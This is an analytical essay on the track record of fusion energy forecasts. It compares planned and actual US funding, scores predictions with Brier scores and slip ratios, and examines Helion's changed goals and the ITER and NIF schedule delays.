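In October 1980 President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes it as a call for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort that would produce a demonstration plant around the end of the century. But the Act only set a goal, and Congress still had to vote the money each year. According to Dean, the government never carried out the Act's provisions. Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is hardly neutral, but the budgets support his account.

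The decline did not begin as soon as Ronald Reagan took office, though. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for members of Congress, found that Reagan requested $460 million for fusion in his first budget, up from $396 million the year before, while cutting the request for renewable energy by more than half. The fusion request reached $483 million for 1985 and fell to $333 million for 1987.

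By then the government had abandoned the date. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985), Alvin Trivelpiece, who ran the department's research office, said there was "less urgency" to have a working reactor by 2000. He also admitted that some problems had proved harder than expected. The new goal was to learn enough so that someone could later decide whether fusion deserved further development.

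Two groups proposed new dates in 1990. In March, leaders of the main fusion laboratories suggested a demonstration plant in 2020 if the magnetic fusion budget rose to about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, 1990). In September, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) recommended a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial plant by 2040. The committee wanted the magnetic budget to start rising at once, from $318 million to $620 million by 1996.

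The Secretary of Energy had already asked the committee for cheaper options. The committee offered one that rose to only $470 million, and warned that this would probably delay the demonstration plant past 2025. The actual 1996 budget was about $204 million in the same 1990 dollars, less than half of the $470 million.

AIP reported that, as late as 1995, a review panel called the dates of 2025 and 2040 reasonable if the necessary funds were available. Congress then cut the budget by about a third and told the department to concentrate on the science. According to Dean, the restructured programme had no target date for a demonstration plant.

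### Planned and actual spending

Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists the yearly budgets and a price index, so readers can compare the budgets with the plan in 1978 dollars.

| Year | Logic II (millions of 1978 dollars) | Logic III (millions of 1978 dollars) | Actual magnetic fusion budget (millions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
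| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 328 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 229 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1994 | 689 | 1,030 | 156 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 105 |

From 1978 to 1998 the budgets totalled about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars. That is 30 per cent of what Logic III required to reach a demonstration reactor, and 42 per cent of what Logic II required over the same years.

Logic II, the lowest funding path with a date, called for a demonstration reactor in 2005. The United States funded fusion at roughly that level for about four years. Budgets were above Logic II in 1978 and 1979, and by the end of 1981 the total was still within four per cent of it. Funding then fell behind, and by 1990 the yearly budget was little more than a quarter of what Logic II required. Baldwin and colleagues' statement that funding had not risen even to Logic II is therefore true of the 1980s but not of the first few years.

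### How good is the excuse?

The lack of money is a good excuse for missing the 1998 date. The United States built only one of the four tokamaks, TFTR. Nobody could have opened a demonstration reactor in 1998 without the two machines meant to come before it, however well the plasma behaved. The miss is therefore almost no evidence about whether the physics would have worked. The money that did arrive also paid for substantial progress. Baldwin and colleagues reported that the ratio of fusion power to heating power had improved more than ten-thousandfold in 15 years, mostly on machines begun before the cuts.

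People who defend the plan also point out that its prediction for the lowest path, Logic I, came true. The country funded fusion as research and got no reactor. This is weak support, because a warning that something "might never" happen is as hard to get wrong as Teller's not-before date. Someone who believed in 1976 that fusion was hopeless at any price would have made the same prediction about Logic I.

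Nobody tried the higher paths, so the defence cannot show that they would have worked. A forecast that was not refuted would not necessarily have come true, and Paz-Soldan comes close to confusing the two when he writes of fusion that if "we fund this work seriously" and train the workforce, "it will happen". The $15 billion was itself a forecast, and it covered machines that nobody had yet designed in detail.

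Some signs suggest the plan was too optimistic. The planners expected TFTR to start up in mid-1981 and be the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium. Spending kept pace with Logic II until about then, yet in 1990 the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee was still recommending that TFTR carry out its tritium experiments, in 1993 or 1994. Under Logic III, work on a reactor with net electricity was to begin in 1985, but that year the U.S. Department of Energy said it was not yet possible to design a fusion reactor. Underfunding may explain part of this, but ITER, which governments did fund, has also run far over its budget and schedule.

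Spending in other countries also complicates the question. In 1976 the planners estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in working years. If that share had held, and a working year had cost the same everywhere, the world would have spent about $14 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1998, or 90 per cent of the Logic III total. The American share probably fell, since by 1990 Europe was spending more than the United States and Japan was spending about as much.

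This calculation is very rough, and $14 billion spread over several programmes buys less than it would in one. Europe, Japan and the United States each built a large tokamak of the same generation, and none went on to build the next machine alone. Still, the calculation suggests that duplicated spending and poor coordination were a large part of the problem, and a shortage of money a smaller part.

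The forecasters of 1976 had reason to hope the money would come. The magnetic fusion budget had grown from $57 million in 1974 to $166 million, and it would nearly double again the next year. They were also offering Congress a list of options with prices, and can't be blamed much if other people later quoted the dates without the prices. The forecasters of 1990 have less of an excuse. They had watched the budget shrink for most of a decade and knew that the 1976 plan and the 1980 Act had both gone unfunded, yet their dates required the budget to roughly double. A reader in 1990 could reasonably have accepted the engineering and still given 2025 a low probability.

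### From a conditional forecast to a probability

Someone who wants to know whether a plant will exist by a certain date needs an unconditional probability. This is the chance that the funding arrives times the chance of success with it, plus the chance that the funding does not arrive times the chance of success without it.

Suppose an engineer thinks that a fully funded programme has a 60 per cent chance of producing a plant on time, and an underfunded one has a 2 per cent chance. Suppose also that the chance of full funding is 20 per cent. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

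- With funding: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12
- Without funding: 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016
- Total: 0.136, or about 14 per cent

The engineer can honestly say "60 per cent if you fund us", but a listener who drops the condition will take away a probability more than four times too high. The total also depends heavily on the chance of funding. Doubling that chance would raise the total to 25 per cent, while raising the engineer's confidence in the funded programme to 90 per cent would raise it only to about 20 per cent. If there are several possible budgets, as in the 1976 plan, the chance of getting each budget is multiplied by the chance of success under it, and the results are added together.

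The same method shows how much a missed date should change anyone's mind. A sceptic might give the fully funded programme only a 10 per cent chance but agree with the engineer about everything else. If the funding never arrives and the plant misses its date, both will have thought a miss 98 per cent likely without the funding, so it gives no reason to prefer one view over the other.

If the funding had arrived and the plant had not, the miss would have favoured the sceptic by a little over two to one, because the engineer would have given it a probability of 40 per cent and the sceptic 90 per cent. A missed date is therefore much evidence about the engineering only if the work was funded. An unfunded miss is evidence about budgets, and it should make people doubt the next forecast that relies on a large increase in funding.

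### Private money as a partial test

Funded attempts may now be on the way, because private investors have started to provide the money that governments did not. As of 2021, the industry had raised a little over $1.8 billion since the 1990s (Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026)). By July 2025 the total was $9.77 billion, including some public money, with $2.64 billion raised in the previous 12 months (World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025)). The industry raised another $4.48 billion over the next year, and the total for 56 companies reached $14.24 billion in July 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026)).

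Those figures come from the industry's own association. A European count that covers 77 companies had already reached €13 billion, or about $15.2 billion, by September 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025). Shortly after the July 2026 count, Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced another $1 billion, which raises the association's total to about $15.2 billion too (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

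Adjusted for inflation, the private total is about a fifth or a quarter of the cost of Logic III, although the unadjusted figures are similar. The 1976 figure of $15.5 billion for Logic III is in 1978 dollars. Prices have risen roughly four- or fivefold since then, depending on the index, so Logic III would cost something like $65 billion to $80 billion today.

Recent funding is more impressive as a yearly rate. Logic III averaged $740 million a year, or between $3 billion and $4 billion in today's money, and private companies raised more than that in the year to July 2026. The US government's fusion science programme had another $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, although adjusted for inflation, that is only about what it had in 1990.

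The comparison makes the present look better than it is in one respect, because the private money is spread over dozens of companies with different designs, while Logic III was a single programme that would have narrowed its choices to one demonstration reactor. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised about $3.7 billion in its three big rounds since 2021, about a twentieth of the Logic III sum.

The companies think they need far less money than the planners of 1976 did. *全球核聚变产业一年融资近45亿美元，加速筹备商业化* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, reports that in this year's industry survey they put the cost of getting to commercial electricity at $100 million to $10.9 billion each, with an average of about $2.7 billion. That average is around a twenty-fifth of the Logic III total. Some of the difference is reasonable, since the companies start with fifty years of publicly funded research and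 much better magnets. But these forecasts come from people trying to raise money, and they deserve at least as much suspicion as the government's did.

Two-thirds of the companies in the survey also named funding as their biggest near-term challenge. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* cites an earlier estimate that companies together needed more than $77 billion in additional funding. So most of them could still miss their dates and blame a lack of money, and some would be right. Companies that have raised what they asked for will be a better test, if they say in advance how much money their dates depend on.

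## What counts as a fair track record when dates and goals move?

To be marked right or wrong, a forecast needs a budget, a date and an event defined clearly enough that people who disagree about fusion would agree on whether it had happened. The speaker also has to give a probability or a plain commitment ("we will"), state any conditions, and be identified so that the result goes on the right record.

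Many statements about fusion fall short of this standard. Shortly before NIF reached a Q above 1, Cartlidge (2022), in *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, quoted two physicists who expected it to do so. Steven Rose of Imperial College saw "every prospect" of success, but nobody can score that forecast because it has no date. Michael Campbell of the University of Rochester thought NIF could do it "over the next 2–5 years", given improvements to the target and the cylinder around it. His forecast has an event, a date and a condition, though "could" leaves the probability open. NIF succeeded within months, so Campbell was, if anything, too cautious.

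A definition can also seem clear at the start but turn out to be ambiguous at the deadline. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or even as a "restaurant", and the bet needed an arbiter. The term "fusion power plant" is at least as ambiguous.

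### The Brier score and a simple rival

The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50 per cent every time gets 0.25.

Suppose that in 2015 a physicist gave a 90 per cent chance that NIF would reach a Q above 1 by the end of 2025, and a 30 per cent chance that some plant would produce net electricity by then. NIF succeeded, so the first forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. No plant produced net electricity, so the second scores (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09. The average is 0.05.

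Whether 0.05 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were, so the physicist's score needs a baseline for comparison. A simple one is a rule that nothing new happens within ten years, which gives both events a probability of zero. The rule scores 1 on NIF and 0 on net electricity, for an average of 0.5, which is much worse than the physicist's 0.05. On net electricity alone, the rule scores better than the physicist.

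The narrower rule "no plant within ten years" requires no knowledge of fusion, yet anyone who had repeated it every year since 1951 would have a perfect score on every forecast that has come due. An expert who had put the chance of a plant within ten years at 10 per cent every year would have scored 0.01, which is slightly worse, and one who had said 60 per cent would have done much worse. A forecaster who can't beat this rule may know a lot about plasma but hasn't shown skill at predicting when power plants will arrive.

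The rule's perfect score will end when the first plant starts up. If that happens in 2040, the rule will have been wrong in each of the ten years from 2030 to 2039, and its average score since 1951 will be 0.112. The expert who always said 10 per cent will average 0.100, which is only slightly better. Someone who said 1 per cent until 2029 and 80 per cent from then on would average less than 0.005. Nearly all the difference between good and bad forecasters comes from the last ten years before the event, and nobody knows whether those years have begun for fusion.

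Scoring a forecaster's skill also takes many forecasts. If one forecaster's "70 per cent" events happen 70 per cent of the time and another's happen 60 per cent of the time, it takes roughly a hundred such forecasts from each to tell them apart. Most people who have given a date for fusion power have given one or two, which is too few to grade their skill, although each forecast can still be judged right or wrong.

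### Target dates, not-before dates and jokes

Takeda and colleagues collected 49 predictions. If we add the wait each one gives to its year of publication, nine fall due by the end of 2026, three of them this year. By that calculation, the field has missed all nine. Judging the predictions by their quoted wording gives a different result.

| Speaker and year | Words quoted | Date | Kind of statement | Result |
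|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge panel, 1986 | Commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away" | 2011 or 2016 | Joke or complaint | Not a forecast |
| A. J. Glass, 1989 | Fusion "was 10 or 20 years away" | 1999 or 2009 | Target date at most, in the past tense | Missed, if it was a forecast |
| John Holdren's committee, 1989 | Large-scale use "at the earliest, 2015", and probably 2030 or later | 2015 | Not-before date | Held |
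| W. Kay, 1991 | A payoff "that is 30 years away" | 2021 | Target date, in passing | Missed |
| *Physics World* article, 2000 | "Still at least 25 years away" | 2025 | Not-before date | Held |
| Stephen Dean, 2005 | "2025 as the target date" for a demonstration plant | 2025 | Target date | Missed |
| I. Cook, 2006 | A plant's design "finalized in twenty years" | 2026 | Target date for a design | No plant, but the words promise only a design |
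| K. Schultz, 2006 | Commercial fusion "still at least 20 years away" | 2026 | Not-before date | Held |
| H. Hornfeld, 2016 | Commercial electricity "probably still 10 years away" | 2026 | Target date | Missed, barring a surprise this month |

Five of the nine are target dates of some kind, but only Hornfeld's is a straightforward forecast of a working plant. Kay's subject was the politics of research funding. Dean was writing a history, and the 2025 date probably comes from an old plan, since the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee recommended it in 1990 on condition of a much larger budget. Hornfeld's forecast also differed from others at the time. Another 2016 article in the same review put the first commercial plant "at least 25 years away".

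The three forecasts that gave a "not before" date were all correct. The review read "at least 25 years" in the article from 2000 as exactly 25, which made the article wrong in 2025, although it was right as written. Cautious people often phrase forecasts this way, so dropping "at least" can count their correct forecasts as misses.

About a dozen of the 49 entries are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Counting them as forecasts has distorted the score little so far, because only the 1986 entry's date has passed. The others have dates of 2046 or later, and scoring them then would mark people wrong for dates they had quoted to make fun of them.

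So the field has not always been wrong about fusion. Holdren's committee was mainstream, and its lower limit was sound. But all the target dates for net electricity that have come due have been missed. That record is what matters for judging a new target date, and the committee's success doesn't change it.

It is harder to say how much credit the cautious forecasters deserve. "At least 100 years" and the lazy rule would both have held just as well as "at least 25". One way to score a not-before date is to convert it into a probability that the event happens sooner. If Holdren's committee meant that large-scale use before 2015 had a 5 per cent chance, it scores 0.0025, which is excellent but no better than the rule's 0. Cautious forecasters earn credit by comparison with people who expected faster progress. The 1976 planners' reference case put a demonstration reactor in 1998, and anyone who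 still expected commercial plants within a decade or so after that did worse than the committee.

### Helion changes its goals

Helion Energy, a company in Washington State, provides two good examples of a goal that moved. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze them with magnets. The plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils. Helion wants to collect that current directly, without a steam turbine. Several physicists doubt that the design can work, but we can check whether Helion has kept its promises without settling that question.

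In November 2021, Helion announced that it had raised $500 million for Polaris, its seventh prototype, under the headline *Helion Raises $500 Million, Targets 2024 for Demonstrating Net Electricity from Fusion* (Helion, 2021). The announcement repeated the date in its text as one Helion "plans to reach". David Kirtley, the chief executive, also wrote that he expected net electricity in 2024 in a post the same day, *Announcing Helion's latest fundraise of $500 million* (Kirtley, 2021).

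The version to score is the company's own, "in 2024", because reporters altered the date slightly. New Atlas wrote "as early as 2024", which sounds like the best case. Wesoff, in *Helion brings in $500M for its novel approach to nuclear fusion*, made it sound like a deadline by writing "by 2024".

Helion did not achieve the result in 2024. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reported this June that no published results had confirmed net power from Polaris. By then Helion had replaced the goal with "demonstrating electricity from fusion".

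Helion has given two explanations for the change. Its *Frequently asked questions*, updated in May 2026, says that the company used "net electricity" in a headline in 2021 and later realised that the industry had no settled definition, so the term "created more confusion than clarity". Its page about Polaris, *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, adds that "net" did not fit the prototype's commercial goals.

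The complaint about definitions has some merit. "Net" could mean that the machine's electrical store ends a pulse fuller than it began, or that the whole building produces more than it uses, which is a very different achievement. But Helion could have picked one meaning and stated it. The company also used the term more firmly than the mention of a headline suggests, since it appeared in the body of the announcement and in the chief executive's post.

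The new goal of demonstrating electricity from fusion is far easier than producing net electricity. Helion will measure the energy in its capacitors, which store electricity for each pulse, before and after a pulse, and try to show that fusion supplied some of the energy recovered. Polaris can store at least 50 MJ, and Helion says it can recover more than 95 per cent of the electricity. Suppose a pulse uses 50 MJ and the machine recovers 47.5 MJ. Fusion would have to add more than 2.5 MJ to produce net electricity in even the mildest sense. Adding 0.01 MJ would be enough to demonstrate electricity from fusion, if the instruments could detect it, though the capacitors would still end up 2.49 MJ short.

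Helion may have had good engineering reasons for not pursuing net electricity in a prototype, but a fair track record should still count Polaris as a miss on net electricity in 2024. It should list the new, easier goal as a separate forecast, which nobody can score yet because Helion's explanations of the goal give no date for it.

The other change concerns Orion, the power plant that Helion is building to supply Microsoft. The usual account of its delay is a little unfair to Helion. According to World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant*, the company expected Orion to be online by 2028 and to reach 50 megawatts or more a year later. Full power was therefore due by about the end of 2029. Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) now puts it at the end of 2030. That is a delay of about one year, though it came little more than a year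 after Helion said it was on schedule.

The promise for 2028 has changed more. In July 2025, when Helion (2025) announced the start of work on the site, it said that its agreement would provide Microsoft with energy from the plant by 2028 and that the company was "on track". In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) found that the company this year removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. The website now gives "initial operations in 2028" without defining the phrase.

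Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference this summer that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She also said that the Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year. Neuhauser points out that it is unclear whether this includes supplying any electricity, and neither company would comment. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a forecasting question can fail, and the requirement to begin operations leaves several open. For example, the plant could arguably meet it by drawing power from the grid to test its magnets.

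Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now describes the 2023 agreement as one for a plant that would "begin initial operations in 2028". Someone who read only that page would conclude that the promise had never changed, so anyone scoring a company needs dated copies of what it said.

Speakers can still revise their forecasts. A forecaster who lowers a probability from 70 to 30 per cent after bad news is doing the job properly, and a scorer can count each probability for as long as it stood. Siebens's frankness about 2028, two years early, is useful to Helion's customers. But a revised probability still refers to the same event. If the event changes, the old forecast remains open until its date, so Helion can still keep or break its promise that Orion will deliver energy by 2028.

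### When did ignition happen?

A forecast can also become impossible to score even if nobody deliberately moves the goal. The forecasting website Metaculus rewards the most accurate forecasters with leaderboard places, medals and cash prizes, according to its *FAQ*. In July 2020, the user Mati_Roy (2020) opened the question *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?*, which 138 people answered, with a median forecast of 21 March 2024. The question closed as "ambiguous" on 16 December 2022, three days after the US government announced NIF's success.

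At least three meanings of "ignition" were in use, and they give three different answers.

| Meaning of ignition | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses heat | 8 August 2021, according to the Livermore team |
| Fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver | 5 December 2022 |
| The same self-heating in a plasma held by magnets | Not yet |

The August 2021 shot produced 1.37 MJ, a Q of 0.72 by the laser-fusion convention. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, told Cartlidge that it had met nine versions of Lawson's criterion and so demonstrated ignition "without ambiguity". He considered Lawson's criterion the definition of ignition that counted, and said passing a Q of 1 would be "the next public relations event". *Quantum effects in plasmas* also dates ignition to the August shot.

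Many others were waiting for a Q of 1. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) explains that the US National Academies had faced the same disagreement in 1997 and settled it by defining ignition as more fusion energy than laser energy. Anyone can check that definition with two numbers. The August shot fell short by that test. The American Physical Society (2022) described the result as ignition, but below the threshold that much of the field was waiting for.

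Even those who preferred a physics-based definition of ignition disagreed on the date. *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022) agrees with Hurricane in rejecting the Academies' definition, which it calls mere breakeven. It defines ignition as the start of a runaway burn and maintains that this "did not occur" in August 2021. Using Lawson's criteria doesn't settle the matter either. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) notes that his original criteria were for a useful reactor, which he took to need an energy gain of 2, and says writers should specify which criteria they mean.

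Explanations of ignition often add to the confusion by using the word "self-sustaining". A fission reactor keeps going by itself once started, but AIP noted that keeping ignition going at NIF would require a continual input of energy.

The forecasts went unscored because the result was ambiguous. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the middle half of their probability between September 2022 and April 2028. By the Academies' definition, ignition came about 15 months before the forecasters' median date, near the early end of that range. A score based on that definition would have recorded a rare case of a fusion event happening sooner than most forecasters expected.

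Metaculus has since used events that are easier to judge. One later question has separate entries for specific values of Q, including one that counts the electricity drawn from the wall. Another, *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility* come into service, specifies the plant's size. In December 2024, the median forecast from its 246 forecasters was December 2040. People could still disagree about what "come into service" means, but not about which of two dates, 16 months apart, counts for the same laser.

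### Whose forecasts people remember

Wesoff called Helion's date of 2024 "a bold claim, even in an industry built on bold claims". Bold claims make better stories. Suppose that 100 people forecast fusion, ten of whom say that it will take ten years and 90 that it will take at least thirty. If newspapers quote each bold forecaster twenty times and each cautious one once, about 69 per cent of the quotations will be bold, although only 10 per cent of the forecasters were. A researcher who later collects the quotations will find a field of reckless optimists. (The numbers are made up, but the effect does not need them to be exact.)

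Helion's 2024 target was unusual. Neuhauser writes that nearly every other fusion developer has aimed for the 2030s at the earliest, so those companies did not miss a target when 2024 passed without net electricity.

Speakers also have different reasons for giving a date. Helion's appeared in the headline of a 2021 funding announcement, and the deal included up to $1.7 billion more if the company reached certain milestones. Neuhauser credits the bold claims with helping Helion raise $1.5 billion since 2013. Also in 2021, a report for the Department of Energy led by the physicist Troy Carter set a target of 2040 for the first pilot plant. That is 16 years later than Helion's date for net electricity, though a pilot plant is a more demanding milestone. Advisory committees have interests too, since their members often work in laboratories that want larger budgets, but a committee does not usually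 lose its funding right away if it gives a late date. It makes sense to list company dates and committee dates in separate tables.

Critics are selective too. SNS's *HELION* (2025) reprints a Reddit user's list of five missed Helion dates from 2014 to 2018, including a 50-megawatt pilot plant by 2019. The list may well be fair, but four of the five lines come from news sites' descriptions of the company's plans. Only one quotes Kirtley, who hoped to reach net energy gain within three years "if our physics holds". A scorer can look up Congress's budget for 1985, but the only way to find out whether Helion's physics holds is to see whether Helion succeeds, so Kirtley's condition doesn't help in scoring his forecast.

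A missed date is evidence mainly about whoever set it. Helion's miss in 2024 is a good reason to doubt its 2030 date, but a much weaker reason to doubt a date from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has a different machine and made different promises. It is still some reason for doubt, because all the companies need hot plasma, durable materials and investors.

### A scoring procedure

Anyone can score a fusion forecast with a notebook and some patience:

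1. Copy the speaker's exact words, with the name and date, from the speaker's own document if there is one. Save a copy of the page.
2. Write down the event, the deadline and any condition. If the event has more than one reasonable meaning, choose one before the deadline and note the others.
3. Label the statement as a target date, a not-before date or a repetition of someone else's number. Leave repetitions out.
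4. If the speaker gave no probability, choose a range that fits the wording, such as 60 to 90 per cent for "we plan to", and don't change it later.
5. At the deadline, check the condition first. If it was not met, mark the forecast void. Otherwise mark the original event as happened, not happened or unclear.
6. Enter any replacement goal as a new forecast, starting on the day the speaker announced it.
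7. Work out the Brier score, and the score of a rule that says nothing new will happen in that time.
8. Keep a separate record for each speaker and each milestone, and include the number of void and unclear results.

Under this procedure, Helion's plan for net electricity in 2024 scores between 0.36 and 0.81, and the rule scores 0. Campbell's forecast that NIF could pass a Q of 1 within five years scores between 0.01 and 0.16 using the same range of probabilities, and the rule scores 1.

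## Do promises about single machines have a better record?

Every date for a working fusion power plant that has come due has been missed, so those dates cannot show how late a plant will be when one finally works. Dates for single experiments come due sooner, and engineers have finished many of those machines. Their record is better but still not good, because builders usually finish late and some finished machines have never performed as hoped.

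### The slip ratio

The slip ratio measures lateness. It is the time a milestone took divided by the time promised for it, with both counted from the promise:

slip ratio = (date reached − date of promise) ÷ (date promised − date of promise)

In the summer of 1976, American planners expected TFTR, the large tokamak at Princeton, to start up in mid-1981, five years later. It made its first plasma in December 1982, after about six and a half years, so its slip ratio is 6.5 ÷ 5, or 1.3. A machine that starts up exactly on time has a ratio of 1.

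Dividing by the promised time puts long and short promises on the same scale. An 18-month delay is serious for a machine due in two years but hardly matters for one due in thirty.

An unfinished machine has no final ratio, but the time already elapsed sets a lower limit. If a builder promised a machine in ten years and is still working on it after fifteen, the ratio will be at least 1.5. Leaving such machines out would make the field's record look better than it is, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished.

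### ITER's dates

ITER has the longest series of official dates, most of them for two milestones. One is first plasma, a test that the assembled machine works. The other is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs to reach its goal of a Q of 10.

| Schedule | First plasma | Years away | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 2006 | 2016 | 10 | 2026 | 20 |
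| July 2010 | November 2019 | 9 | March 2027 | 17 |
| About 2012 | 2020 | 8 | 2027 | 15 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 9 or 10 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034, as part of a longer research phase | 10 | 2039 | 15 |

Accounts of the original schedule differ. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay* gives 2016 for first plasma. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives 2018 for first plasma and 2026 for deuterium-tritium operation. The table counts the years to both milestones from 2006, when the members signed the ITER agreement.

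Over 18 years, every one of these schedules put ITER's first plasma eight to ten years away. A ten-year version of the joke about fusion power fits that record quite well, although the joke describes the field's forecasts poorly.

When ITER announced its 2010 schedule, its council asked staff to look for ways to start deuterium-tritium operation a year early, but the project's managers had also allowed for 20 months of delay to first plasma. November 2019 was the "early finish", according to a document from IPFN, a Portuguese fusion institute. An analysis of the uncertainties had put the late finish in July 2021. First plasma is already more than five years overdue by that later date, and the current plan puts it more than twelve years after it.

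In 2016 ITER moved first plasma to December 2025. ITER's *It's now official* called the new schedule "the best technically achievable path forward". Such a date leaves little room for surprises, so it is closer to an earliest possible date than to a forecast. That November, ITER added a 2035 date for deuterium-tritium operation and cited 18 months of strong performance as a reason for confidence (ITER, 2016).

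The 2024 revision is harder to score. It delayed the start of operation by roughly a decade, as Physics World reported in its headline, but deuterium-tritium operation by only four years, and it left fusion with deuterium alone at about 2035 (ITER, 2024). The machine will also be more complete when it starts. In the presentation *The ITER Project*, ITER's director-general described the first plasma once planned for 2025 as a brief test of "minimal scientific value" (Barabaschi, 2024). ITER therefore says the 2016 and 2024 schedules cannot be directly compared, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*.

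That is a reasonable point about the science. Counted from 2016, the slip ratio is about 1.2 for deuterium-tritium operation on the current plan and about 2 for first plasma. The smaller ratio is the better guide to when ITER will produce useful fusion results. Still, ITER put first plasma in the headline of its 2016 announcement, so that date counts as a miss.

### Why ITER was late

In 2007 the GAO, the US government's auditor, noted that the United States had agreed to supply parts for ITER without a complete design or a firm estimate of their cost, and warned that management problems could delay construction. In *Fusion Energy* (2014), the GAO found that the estimated cost of the American share had risen from $1.1 billion to $3.9 billion and that its completion date had slipped by 20 years. Cost estimates for the hardware had grown as engineers worked out the designs. The Department of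 Energy could not set a new date, partly because the international schedule it depended on was unreliable.

An independent report in 2014 was harsher. According to Physics World, it described the project as in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul.

ITER's structure makes it hard to manage. Each of the seven members makes a share of the parts, and several may make pieces of the same system. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes how this affected the magnets. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of the niobium-tin strand that the strongest magnets need. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, which nine suppliers took about eight years to make. The magnets took about 17 years in all.

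Some finished parts were also faulty. Welders have to join the vacuum vessel's sectors into a ring, but the sectors' edges had the wrong shape, so workers had to add metal and machine them again. Corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, and engineers decided to replace the pipes. Assembly of the core did not restart until September 2024. The pandemic had meanwhile disrupted supplies and quality control. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) also reports a late design change, from beryllium to tungsten for the wall facing the plasma, which cost about $1 billion.

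These are mostly problems of manufacturing and organisation. ITER has not yet had the chance to be late because its plasma behaved badly.

The project has kept to its schedule since 2024. In July this year workers installed the sixth of the machine's nine large sections almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027 (Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026)). This is good news, but it covers two years of a fifteen-year plan, and the managers had also had 18 good months by 2016.

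### NIF worked, but not as planned

The long delay at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) came after construction. NIF began operating in 2009, and its researchers aimed to reach ignition by 2012. They first got a Q above 1 in December 2022.

The slip ratio depends on when the promise began. Counting from 2006, when the formal ignition campaign started, ignition took 16 years instead of six, a ratio of 2.7. Counting from 2009, when the researchers switched on the full laser, it took 13 years instead of three, a ratio of 4.3. The earlier start is fairer because they had already committed to the goal before 2009.

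By 2018 the laser had delivered 2.15 MJ, above its design figure of 1.8 MJ, as Windridge (2018) reported in *Nuclear fusion*. The harder problem was crushing the fuel evenly. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, by Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu, explains that small irregularities grow as the capsule's shell rushes inwards. Spikes of cold, dense material push into the hot centre and leave less of it to start the burn.

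Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, lists the results shot by shot:

| Date | Fusion energy (MJ) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 3.1 | 1.51 |

Between September 2013 and February 2021, Q rose about twelvefold, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, it would have reached 1 in about 2028. Instead, Q rose another seventeenfold in 22 months, because once the fuel starts to heat itself, a slightly better implosion releases far more energy. NIF reached a Q of 1 more than five years ahead of its earlier trend, though ten years later than its researchers had promised.

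So a long delay is weak evidence of how much longer a project will take if its result depends on crossing a threshold. In 2018 Windridge correctly reported that NIF's output was less than a thirtieth of what ignition needed, and NIF reached ignition four years later.

### Machines that fell short and machines nobody built

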